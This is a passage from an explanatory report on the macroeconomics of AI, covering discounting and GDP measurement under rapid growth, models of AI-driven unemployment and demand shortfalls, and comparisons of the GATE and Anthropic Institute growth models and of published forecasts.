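where c is consumption. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, the sum is finite only when

ρ > (1 − φ) × g

When φ is above 1, the sum stays finite at any positive growth rate because well-being has an upper limit. This is the case in DICE, which sets φ at 1.5. When φ is 0.5 and ρ is 1 percent, the sum becomes infinite once growth reaches 2 percent.

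When φ is exactly 1, well-being is the logarithm of consumption, and the sum stays finite at any constant growth rate. It becomes infinite if the growth rate itself keeps rising by a yearly percentage greater than ρ. If ρ is below 2 percent, for example, this happens when the growth rate rises from 2 to 2.04 percent in one year and by another 2 percent of its value every year after that. The planner then can't compare policies, since two different plans can both have infinite value.

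### Interest rates

The Ramsey saving rule, rearranged, gives the interest rate for any rate of growth:

r = p + qg

Here p and q play the roles of ρ and φ. Set p at 1.5 percent and q at 1.45.

| Growth | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 23% |
| 30% | 45% |

People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so they save only if the return is very high. When a climate model discounts future losses at that return, distant losses count for much less. Losing 1 percent of output in 50 years is equivalent to losing 0.31 percent of today's output if growth is 2 percent, but only 0.03 percent if growth is 15 percent, even though output is much larger by then.

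Before a singularity, the rule stops producing usable prices. When e is 1, a promise of one dollar in 45 years is worth 1.8 cents today, compared with 14 cents under steady 2 percent growth. A promise of one dollar in 50 years is worth nothing today.

At 30 percent growth, the rule also requires capital to return 45 percent after depreciation and people to save 70 percent of output. Economists estimate q from far smaller changes and have no evidence that it stays the same at such high growth rates. The rule also treats everyone as one household. If the gains go mainly to owners of capital, a worker whose consumption is not growing has no reason to demand 45 percent interest.

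### What GDP measures when prices shift

Real GDP adds up quantities using prices, so it becomes ambiguous when prices change greatly. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on AI services, and the quantity of those services rises a hundredfold in one year while the quantity of everything else stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between AI services and everything else is 0.5, the relative price of AI services falls by a factor of 10,000.

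| Method | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| Last year's prices | 990% |
| This year's prices | 0.1% |
| Geometric average of the two | 230% |
| Gain in well-being, in equivalent income | 11% |

The United States uses the geometric average, which works well when prices change little between periods. If the same hundredfold rise took many years, statisticians could link the small yearly changes and get close to 11 percent. After a sudden leap, the 230 percent would count as explosive growth, although consumers gained about as much as from a few good years.

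Erdil and Besiroglu partly guard against this by defining explosive growth using statistics that include new products and are sampled at short enough intervals. They also require output to be 30 percent above its previous peak, so that a fast recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

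## What if AI suddenly removes jobs and not people?

The growth models in the last section assume full employment, as the Solow and Ramsey models do. Machines take over one task after another, but wages adjust until firms want to hire everyone. People also buy everything that firms produce, because they invest whatever they don't consume. In these models, AI can therefore hurt workers only by lowering their pay.

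Suppose AI takes over enough tasks to cut labour's share of output from two thirds to 60 percent, and output would rise by 5 percent if everyone stayed employed. The average wage is labour's share times output per worker, so

new wage = (0.60 / 0.667) × 1.05 = 0.945 of the old wage

In the Solow model, everyone keeps their job, but wages fall by 5.5 percent. If wages can't fall, firms lay people off until the marginal product of labour rises back to the old wage. With Cobb-Douglas production and a fixed capital stock, 13 percent of workers lose their jobs, and output ends 3.5 percent lower than before AI improved.

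Employers rarely cut pay in money terms. In the model in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper that takes this into account, AI causes unemployment in the short run unless the central bank supports demand. In the example, everyone would keep a job only if prices rose by about 6 percent while pay stayed the same.

A sudden population loss raises wages because it makes labour scarce. When AI displaces workers, the same number of people compete for fewer tasks. If 30 percent of workers lost their jobs and machines didn't replace their output, total output would fall by 21 percent, just as it would if they had died. But the population would be unchanged, so output per person would also fall by 21 percent.

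Wages can rise even when AI displaces workers. In the example, wages would rise if AI raised output by more than 11 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI always raises output per worker, but lowers wages if it is a perfect substitute for labour. In the paper's main case, where AI and labour complement each other, wages rise even though labour's share of income falls.

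Economists have done very little research on mass unemployment caused by technology. D'Orlando, in *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI*, blames this on a nearly universal belief that full unemployment is impossible.

### AI that learns from the people it replaces

Labour-search models allow for unemployment because people need time to find work. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, built one in which AI learns from the workers who use it. Its two central equations are

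growth rate of AI capability = μH − δ

yearly change in employment = f × (1 − H) − (σ + ρμA) × H

A is AI capability, H is the share of people with jobs, and f is the rate at which unemployed people find work. AI learns from workers at rate μ and loses capability through errors at rate δ. Jobs end for ordinary reasons at rate σ, and ρ measures how exposed jobs are to AI.

More capable AI makes workers more productive, so firms create more jobs. It also gives firms more frequent chances to replace workers. When such a chance comes, the firm first tries to negotiate a lower wage. It replaces the worker only if the AI is worth more than the job is worth to the firm and the worker together.

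The economy can end up in one of three states:

- AI loses capability faster than it learns, and the labour market returns to normal.
- Firms replace workers until AI has just enough people left to learn from to make up for its errors. Employment then settles at δ/μ.
- Productivity grows so fast that firms prefer to keep their workers. AI capability grows without limit, and employment rises slightly.

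With Wang and Wong's numbers for the United States, the economy reaches the second state. Employment falls from 95 to 73 percent, a 23 percent drop, while output per worker rises to 4.7 times its old level. About half of the job losses come in the first five years. The version the Richmond Fed released in February 2026 keeps these figures but reverses a smaller finding. Job losses now come more slowly when firms can create more vacancies, whereas in the May 2025 version they came faster.

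People in this model move in and out of unemployment. In the long run, the equations imply that an average job lasts just under six months and an unemployed person finds a new one in about two. They also imply that employment falls by about 9 percentage points in the first year, because every job initially has a 36 percent chance of going to AI within a year. Nothing like this happened in the three years after the release of ChatGPT, when US unemployment stayed below 5 percent.

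The long-run loss of 23 percent depends only on δ/μ, and the evidence for μ is poor. Wang and Wong take it from the "learning rate" used to train neural networks, commonly 0.001, and apply it to every hour that people work with AI. But the learning rate sets how far a program adjusts a network at each training step, not how much AI learns from an hour of someone's work. They give a usual range of 0.0001 to 0.01. At the top of that range, the formula leaves only 7 percent of people employed, and at the bottom, AI never takes off.

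They also report that the model matches a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7 percent growth. That forecast is for a total gain in world GDP over ten years, whereas productivity in the model grows by 7 percent a year and doubles in a decade.

With the main parameter values, the economy can follow only one path. But if firms receive 95 percent of the gains from each job instead of half, the economy can reach either the second or the third state from the same starting point. Which one it reaches depends on what firms expect. If they expect fast productivity growth, they keep their workers, AI learns from those workers, and productivity does grow fast. If they expect slow growth, they replace workers, so AI learns more slowly and productivity grows slowly.

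With other parameter values, infinitely many paths lead to the second state, and employment rises and falls along the way. To get this result, Wang and Wong make three large changes. They give firms all the gains from each job, make hiring respond more strongly to profits, and assume that 1 percent more AI capability raises productivity by 6 percent instead of about 1 percent. Other economists have used similar values for bargaining and hiring, but Wang and Wong cite no evidence for the 6 percent.

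### A threshold where output drops

In Wang and Wong's model output rises while employment falls. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, describes an economy where better automation can lower output as well. A single firm sells all goods and employs all workers. It has 50 units of capital, cannot get more, and divides them between two methods:

old method: output = constant × √(capital × labour)

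automation: output = B × capital

B starts at zero and rises as AI improves. People stop working if the wage falls below 2. Nothing changes until B reaches 1, when capital becomes as productive without workers as with them. The firm then moves capital to automation and employs nobody by the time B reaches about 1.2. The table follows from Barkan's equations.

| | Before automation | B = 1.2 | B = 2 |
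|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Wages | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for the firm and owners of capital | 54 | 60 | 100 |

The firm accepts a 40 percent fall in output because it saves even more on wages. Output recovers only when B reaches 2. Data from before the threshold contain no sign of the coming change.

Barkan attributes the drop to the lack of competition and says models with competitive markets don't show it. But his equations produce a drop under competition too. If many firms compete for the same workers and capital, output starts at about 108 and falls to 60 at nearly the same threshold.

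The drop comes from the assumption about workers, who all stop working if the wage falls by roughly a tenth from its starting level of about 2.2. The competitive models Barkan has in mind assume that people work at any wage, and under that assumption output doesn't fall in his model either. Such a sharp response to a pay cut may be realistic where pay barely covers subsistence, or where benefits are nearly as high as wages. It is much less likely where most people earn far more than they need to survive.

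Barkan also keeps the capital stock fixed, which makes sense if AI improves faster than firms can build machines. If owners invested part of their higher income, output would recover sooner.

### Who buys the output?

In Barkan's model, the owners of capital buy whatever the workers no longer can. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* examines what happens if the owners don't want to. He imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers all pick coconuts. When machines take over coconut picking too, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

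Imas turns this into a formula in which demand determines output:

output = basic spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Basic spending is what people would buy whatever their income. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, average spending from an extra dollar is 62 cents, and basic spending of 38 gives output of 100. If AI then cuts labour's share of income to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent, that average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise basic spending only to 40, since people already have most of what they want, and output falls to 52.

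How much basic spending responds to lower prices is therefore crucial. The next table uses the same formula.

| Basic spending after AI | Output falls if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 76 (doubled) | 6% |

Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely, partly because labour's share would have to collapse. That is true only if lower prices raise spending a lot. In his own example, a fall in labour's share from 60 to 56 percent would be enough to reduce output. His stronger argument is that people keep finding new things to want. The price of artificial light has fallen by a factor of 40,000 since 1800. People did not use 40,000 times as much light, but they began to buy other things, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games.

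Investment is the other standard reply. The models in the last section turn all saving into new machines, so automation speeds up growth by moving income to owners who save more. In the demand argument, firms that expect weak sales don't build machines, so the same saving lowers output. When Imas adds investment to his example, it has to rise from 15 to over 50 percent of output to keep the economy at its old size. Lower interest rates encourage investment, but rates can't fall far below zero. If they reach that floor before investment has risen enough, output drops to about 37.

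Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, put this argument into a full model with investment and a central bank. AI raises the share of income that goes to capital from 40 to 43 percent, and potential output by 10 percent. If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, the amount that owners want to consume and invest doesn't change. In equilibrium their income doesn't change either, and since it is now a larger share of the total, the total has to shrink:

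new output / old output = 0.40 / 0.43 = 0.93

Output falls by 7 percent, and the model's equations imply that employment falls by about 13 percent. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same AI raises output by about 10 percent as firms build more capital.

A slump can therefore happen without a collapse in labour's share, but only if the central bank doesn't respond to rising unemployment. Most central banks would cut interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf identify two obstacles to this. Real wages may have to fall at first to keep everyone employed, and if pay is rigid, they fall only through higher inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. Employment subsidies would help with both, because they lower firms' costs and raise workers' income.

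Transfers can also support demand. Imas suggests a public fund that owns capital and pays everyone a dividend. In his example, workers earn only 5 percent of income and would need roughly another 52 percent of all income in transfers just to keep output at its old level. Much smaller transfers would be enough if the loss of wages were less extreme.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why competing firms keep automating even when it destroys demand for their own products. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same work for 30. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income elsewhere and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If that loss is spread evenly across seven firms, the one that automates saves 70 and loses only 5 in sales. Its net gain is 65, although the industry as a whole gains only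 35. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them, even if everyone foresees the result.

Competition makes this problem worse, because a monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop automating sooner. A tax of 30 on each automated task would correct the problem, but a universal basic income would not, because it adds the same amount to sales however much firms automate. In the main version of the model, however, every firm keeps producing the same quantity, and lower demand only lowers prices. The model is a good argument that firms may automate too much, but it provides little evidence about whether production would collapse.

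### Too little saving

Imas describes another way automation can lower output, from *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In their model, people work when young, save part of their wages, and live on their savings when old. Those savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. Some workers write software. At first, that software becomes useless almost immediately.

When software starts to last longer, programmers are in high demand, and wages and saving rise. Eventually the stock of old software competes with the people who write new code. Many programmers move to service jobs that machines can't do, and wages fall there as well. Young people then have less to save, so the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation with a low propensity to save, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. Wages end 25 percent lower and the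 capital stock 65 percent lower. If the propensity to save is much higher, people end up permanently better off.

In this model, nobody is unemployed and firms sell everything they make. The decline takes generations because each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments or pension funds would have time to save more. The model is therefore of little use for studying sudden job losses, but it shows that AI could leave people poorer even after they had all found new work.

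The two arguments differ on whether the people who gain from automation save too much, which makes demand collapse, or spend too much, which runs down capital. Fornaro and Wolf cite evidence that the richest households save a larger share of their income, which makes weak demand the more likely problem. Giving money to people who will spend it supports demand but does little to rebuild capital. Imas favours shared ownership of capital partly because it could help with both problems. He would forbid people to sell their shares, because someone who sold them could end up with neither wages nor capital.

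## How do models built for AI handle abrupt change?

In most of the models so far, the modeller enters AI as a number, such as a jump in TFP or a fall in labour's share of income. Two recent models represent AI in more detail. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates what AI can do from how much people invest in it. The other model, published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, takes AI's abilities as given and calculates their effects on output, wages and jobs until 2030.

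### From investment to automation in GATE

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, describe a Ramsey model of the world economy. An imagined planner divides output between consumption and four investments: ordinary capital, AI chips, research on better chips and research on better algorithms. The last three add to effective compute, the number of calculations AI systems can do in a year, adjusted for the quality of their algorithms:

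effective compute = yearly calculations of all chips × software efficiency

Research improves hardware and software through the same kind of idea equation as in the first section:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (research spending)^λ / efficiency^φ

Here θ sets the overall pace and φ has the same role as β. Better software speeds up every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only new chips. About 30 percent of the chip stock fails or becomes obsolete each year.

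The planner then splits effective compute between training new AI systems and running existing ones. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Below a certain threshold, extra training adds nothing. Above it,

share of tasks automated = f + (1 − f) × log(C / threshold) / log(T / threshold)

where f is the share at the start, C is the compute behind the largest AI system, and T is the compute at which AI can do every task. Each tenfold increase in C therefore automates the same additional share of tasks. If f is 5 percent and T is 10,000 times the threshold, for example, each tenfold increase adds 24 percentage points. Running a system for longer can partly replace training. In one of Erdil and colleagues' examples, a hundredfold increase in the compute for running a system counts as much as a tenfold increase in training.

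The compute left for running AI provides digital workers:

digital workers on a task = compute for running AI on that task / compute that matches one person

Harder tasks need more compute per digital worker. People and digital workers are perfect substitutes in an automated task, but the tasks themselves complement each other:

labour = (sum over all tasks of (people + digital workers)^p)^(1/p)

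output = TFP × labour^(1−a−b) × capital^a × land^b

Total factor productivity is constant, so AI raises output only by adding to labour and by making more capital worth building. The planner reinvests part of the extra output in AI, which raises output further.

Growth can be very fast long before AI can do every task. The substitution parameter p is −0.65 by default, which gives an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. If AI supplies unlimited digital workers for 30 percent of tasks and all human workers move to the other 70 percent, the labour term becomes 0.7^(1/p − 1) = 2.5 times as large. With a labour exponent of 0.7, output rises by 88 percent before anyone builds more capital. Over four years, that is 17 percent growth a year. If workers cannot change tasks, output rises by 47 percent. If they can move freely but the elasticity is 0.3, it rises by 43 percent.

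### What keeps the path continuous

GATE has two main devices against sudden jumps. One is the automation curve, which makes the share of automated tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. The other is adjustment costs, which make fast expansion expensive. If x is the rate of new chip purchases per year relative to the existing stock, the planner pays

cost relative to the value of the stock = ((1 + jx)^k − 1) / (jk)

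where j and k set how soon and how steeply costs rise. Erdil and colleagues consider values of k above 2, since a chip factory takes about two years to build and its suppliers cannot expand quickly. The table uses j = 1 year and k = 3.

| New chips per year, relative to the existing stock | Average price, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2.3 |
| 300% | 7 |
| 900% | 37 |

Adjustment costs are lower for ordinary capital. If the planner spends an amount equal to the whole capital stock in a year, and the adjustment time is one year, the equation implies that about 27 percent of the money is lost. Epoch AI puts the loss at around 70 percent in its documentation, but this appears to be a mistake, since that is roughly the share that survives.

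Both devices allow abrupt change. If T is only ten times the threshold and training compute grows tenfold in a year, AI goes from automating its starting share of tasks to automating all of them within that year. Modellers can also replace the automation curve with any other, including one with a sudden step. But GATE's solution method might work poorly with a step, because it improves a first guess by following slopes, and a step has no usable slope.

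The planner also foresees the whole path, so it prepares for any coming leap, which moves the abrupt change to the start of the simulation. According to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI under the default settings. The announcement describes 10 percent of output as about a 50-fold increase over actual spending, so the first-year jump is roughly a hundredfold. In effect, the simulation begins with an unforeseen shock, as if everyone had suddenly learned how much AI will be worth.

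### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

With the default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) considers this extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted with disbelief. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but explosive growth of over 30 percent a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

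Epoch AI offers three optional additions that slow growth in the model. One lowers the return on research, to represent firms that capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third stops people from moving between tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

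In that run, the planner starts out believing that AI is equally likely to stall at 30 percent of tasks or to eventually automate all of them. It can't tell which will happen until automation passes 30 percent. Its estimate of the chance of full automation then jumps from 50 to 100 percent, and it revises all its investments. This is the only important thing the planner in GATE learns after the start.

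The growth figures depend on investment that did not happen. Potlogea and Ho report that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion in the default run, or 24 percent of world output. Adding the lower return on research and the uncertainty reduced this to around 15 percent. By comparison, OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project was considered enormous at the time. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may know of obstacles that GATE leaves out. The possibility of missing obstacles deserves at least as much weight, because a model whose optimal investment is so far above actual spending has probably left out something important.

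Epoch AI doesn't present the results as its own forecasts. It also warns that some may be optimisation errors, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. The 30 percent example above shows, without the rest of the model, that large accelerations can begin well before full automation, so that claim is more credible than any date from the model.

### At full automation

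Once AI can do every task, the number of people no longer limits the labour term. The planner can accumulate labour by building chips, just as it accumulates capital, and growth approaches a roughly constant rate. Further training has no use in the equations, because there are no tasks left to automate or run more efficiently. In reality, it might produce AI that can do things no human can.

Physical limits eventually stop this growth. Hardware and software efficiency approach fixed maximums, and the heat from computing limits total compute to 2 × 10^38 calculations a year, a figure based on 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth. With TFP also constant, adding chips and capital cannot raise output forever.

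In GATE, Erdil and colleagues kept total factor productivity constant partly because consumption could become unbounded for many parameter values if AI also sped up research in the rest of the economy. GATE stays solvable near full automation partly because it leaves out this feedback.

Sceptics point out that GATE has no delay between inventing an AI system and using it, no robots for physical tasks and no firms with market power. Erdil and colleagues add that it omits the data needed for training, the creation of new human tasks, and wages and interest rates. Some AI researchers, by contrast, think GATE is too cautious, because they expect AI to improve its own software very quickly while the rest of the economy changes little. In GATE, improving software by several orders of magnitude in a year would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000 percent, because output pays for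 research.

### Five inputs for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic Institute's model, which represents AI with five inputs. The model divides US workers into a cognitive group, which covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else. The cognitive group makes up 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only that group's tasks.

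| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: how often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in logs | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of uses where AI replaces the worker | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

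The first two inputs follow logistic curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off:

share in year t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − midpoint)))

The first input can rise until it covers all cognitive work, and the second can rise to 100 percent. The gain per use follows a straight line, and the last two inputs stay constant within each scenario. The figures for 2026 are based partly on measurements of AI use, but those for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to them.

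Labour receives 60 percent of income before AI. By Hulten's theorem, AI then raises the logarithm of TFP in the substantial scenario by about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This is slightly too high because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks that AI makes cheaper take a smaller share of spending. The exact formula, leaving out new ideas, is

rise in log TFP = −2 × ln(1 − 0.6 × affected share × diffusion × (1 − e^(−gain/2)))

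which gives 0.029. With the extreme inputs, the simple product is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144 and the exact figure is 0.122. TFP rises by 13 percent instead of the 15.5 percent that the simple formula implies, so the theorem overstates the log gain by 18 percent here, compared with 11 percent in the substantial scenario.

Even the extreme scenario contains no jump. The next table follows from its curves, again leaving out new ideas.

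| Start of year | Share of all tasks done with AI | TFP above the path without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 2028 | 7% | 2.4% |
| 2029 | 17% | 6.3% |
| 2030 | 30% | 13% |

The scenarios produce the following results. The growth rate covers the year before the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
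| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to the path without AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to the path without AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by much more than TFP because automation moves tasks from people to machines, which raises the demand for capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent above its path without AI. Workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, so total labour income hardly changes and nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital.

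New ideas contribute very little to the rise in TFP. Research receives a fixed share of GDP on top of its usual trend, so the extreme scenario eventually makes the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger, which accounts for less than half a percentage point of the 13.4 percent rise in TFP. Korinek and colleagues call the estimate a likely lower bound. In their model, new ideas don't improve AI, so any speed-up from AI that improves itself has to be included in the assumed gain per use.

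When the model was run on the expectations of 10,980 surveyed US adults, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI. That is close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The answers depended heavily on the question. When cognitive workers judged from a list of eight tasks, their median estimate was that AI would handle 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When they were asked about their own working hours, the median was only 27 percent.

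### Slow wages and slow job searches

In the model, AI causes unemployment only when wages lag behind. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the old wage. A low enough wage would keep them all employed, but wages close only half of the gap to that level each year. After some workers quit anyway, firms lay off any others they don't want at the current wage.

Laid-off workers can look for jobs in both cognitive and other occupations, but they search much less effectively outside their own group. About six cognitive workers count as one full searcher in other occupations in normal times, compared with 25 in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues chose the higher number because many people would be searching at once for jobs that other employers had not yet created. Those employers also advertise only part of their extra jobs each month, from a tenth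 in the modest scenario to half in the extreme one.

Wage flexibility determines whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs. The table varies it in the extreme scenario.

| Wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage | Unemployment among cognitive workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42% | 2.6% | +37% |
| 50% (main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29% |

Evidence on people who keep their jobs suggests wage rigidity of about 90 percent, while pay for new hires adjusts quickly. Korinek and colleagues use 50 percent because they expect pay to become more flexible after a large and permanent shock, as it did in 2009 and 2020. That is reasonable, but nobody has observed a shock like the one in the extreme scenario, so an estimate of 24 percent unemployment is as defensible as one of 18 percent.

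The larger problem is that, as Korinek and colleagues say, their model cannot show layoffs reducing spending and so causing further layoffs. In Fornaro and Wolf's model from the last section, output falls by 7 percent when capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent and the central bank doesn't respond. In the extreme scenario, the share rises to 55 percent, and by the same formula output would fall by 27 percent if the real interest rate stayed fixed. A central bank would surely respond, but leaving out the effect of layoffs on spending matters most in this scenario.

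The model also leaves out catastrophes, politics, ordinary business cycles, financial crises and robots. The lack of robots is the main reason it stops at 2030. Running the extreme curves for longer would be misleading, because the logistic curves level off and AI's contribution to TFP growth would peak at about 7 percentage points in 2030 and fall to about 5 by 2032. Growth of 15 percent therefore occurs near the steepest part of an S-curve, and the model gives no reason to expect it to last.

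### Capital that arrives at once

GATE makes fast investment expensive, but the Anthropic Institute's model has no equation for investment at all. Capital follows a simple rule:

percentage rise in capital = 3 × percentage rise in its gross return

Both rises are relative to the path without AI, and the extra capital appears in the same month as the higher return. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that an elasticity of 3 implies more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify it by noting that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two with money from around the world.

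The model's figures for capital, output and depreciation imply that the extreme scenario requires investment of about three quarters of US GDP from mid-2026 to 2030, compared with a quarter without AI. The substantial scenario requires a little over a third. Foreign investors could pay for some of this, but they would probably also want to build data centres in their own countries.

Lowering the elasticity to 1 reduces the extreme scenario's GDP gain from 32 percent to 21 percent, and the average wage ends 9 percent below its path without AI instead of 10 percent above. Investment would still have to exceed half of GDP. The lower elasticity is more plausible for rapid change, so the model's prediction of higher average wages is doubtful.

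### The same shock in both models

The two models make different parts of the economy slow.

| | GATE | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | Depend on investment | Fixed in advance |
| Adoption | As soon as compute allows | Fixed in advance, on an S-curve |
| Capital | Fast growth costs more | Arrives at once |
| Workers who lose tasks | Move at once or never | Lose jobs and search for new ones |
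| Foresight | The whole path, or the odds | One month, for employers |
| Number of people | Grows at a fixed rate | Labour force grows at a fixed rate |

The World Bank has taken a third approach by extending an existing model, MANAGE, to AI. MANAGE represents the industries of a single country, and economists have used it mainly for energy and climate policy. It solves one year at a time, so people in the model don't prepare for a future leap, even a predictable one.

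Suppose AI software became ten times as efficient overnight. In GATE, the number of digital workers on tasks that AI can already do could rise tenfold at once. New abilities would take longer, because the planner has to train a larger system first. If training compute had been quadrupling every year and kept doing so from its new level, the largest system would grow tenfold in about half a year, instead of the 20 months it would take without the leap.

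If a modeller entered all of the extreme scenario's changes in a single month, the equations in the Anthropic Institute's model would still have a solution. Firms would lay off more than a fifth of cognitive workers almost immediately, because wages would hardly have moved. The job-search equations would then plausibly describe the slow return to work. But the capital stock would also grow by tens of percent in that month, which is impossible, so the figures for output and wages would be far too high at first.

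Neither model includes a sudden loss of people, though a modeller could add one to GATE by lowering the number of workers. If unlimited digital workers did 30 percent of tasks and all human workers did the rest, losing 30 percent of people would still reduce the labour term by 30 percent and output by 22 percent, the same as without AI. Digital workers could make up for the loss only once AI could do the remaining tasks.

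## What do such shocks imply for forecasts of AI-driven growth?

Both models in the last section produce many paths, but people who ask about AI and growth usually want one number. That number can mislead badly if AI might cause a break. In an invented example, a forecaster sees three possible outcomes for the next ten years.

| Outcome | Chance | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
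| Growth of 2% a year | 85% | 1.22 |
| Growth of 20% a year | 10% | 6.19 |
| Output ends 40% below today | 5% | 0.60 |

The median of this forecast is growth of 2 percent a year. Average output is 1.69 times today's, equivalent to growth of about 5.4 percent a year. Neither figure describes the boom or the disaster, and none of the three outcomes has 5.4 percent growth.

The median also responds poorly to new information. If the chance of a boom doubles to 20 percent and the chance of ordinary growth falls to 75 percent, the median stays at 2 percent while the mean rises to 8.1 percent. The mean also depends on how it is calculated. In the original example, averaging growth rates instead of levels gives 3.5 percent.

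Forecasters often report a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile alongside the median. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) plots such a range for macroeconomists' near-term GDP forecasts, because the median doesn't show how spread out or lopsided they are. This works well when outcomes cluster around one value, but in the invented example both ends of the range would be 2 percent, because the disaster lies below the 10th percentile and the boom above the 90th.

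### Baselines, conditional forecasts and scenarios

Published figures for AI-driven growth also differ in kind. A baseline is what a forecaster expects, all things considered. A conditional forecast is what they expect if something happens first, such as fast AI progress. A scenario is a possibility that someone has worked through without giving it a probability.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (Epoch AI's GATE). *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) puts the gap between such forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. But much of that gap comes from comparing baselines with scenarios, so it overstates how much economists disagree about what will happen.

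The two highest entries in Cunningham's list are both scenarios. In one, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI can do all work within 20 years, and find growth of 18 percent a year. They call this their "baseline AGI" scenario, which is easy to mistake for a baseline forecast. The other comes from GATE, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The list gives both figures as growth added by AI, but they are total growth rates.

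Several of the low estimates share methods or inputs, so they are not fully independent. The IMF's estimate for Europe uses practically the same exposure, adoption and cost savings as Acemoglu's. A European Central Bank estimate uses his framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his adoption rate. Among the higher estimates, the Bank for International Settlements took its productivity boost of 1.5 percentage points a year partly from Goldman Sachs, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence.

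People at AI companies tend to give much higher figures, usually without probabilities. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark tied the $44 trillion figure to "singularity-like conditions" and called the prospect outlandish.

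Some economists now expect growth well above the historical 2 percent. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say they are not making a forecast. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

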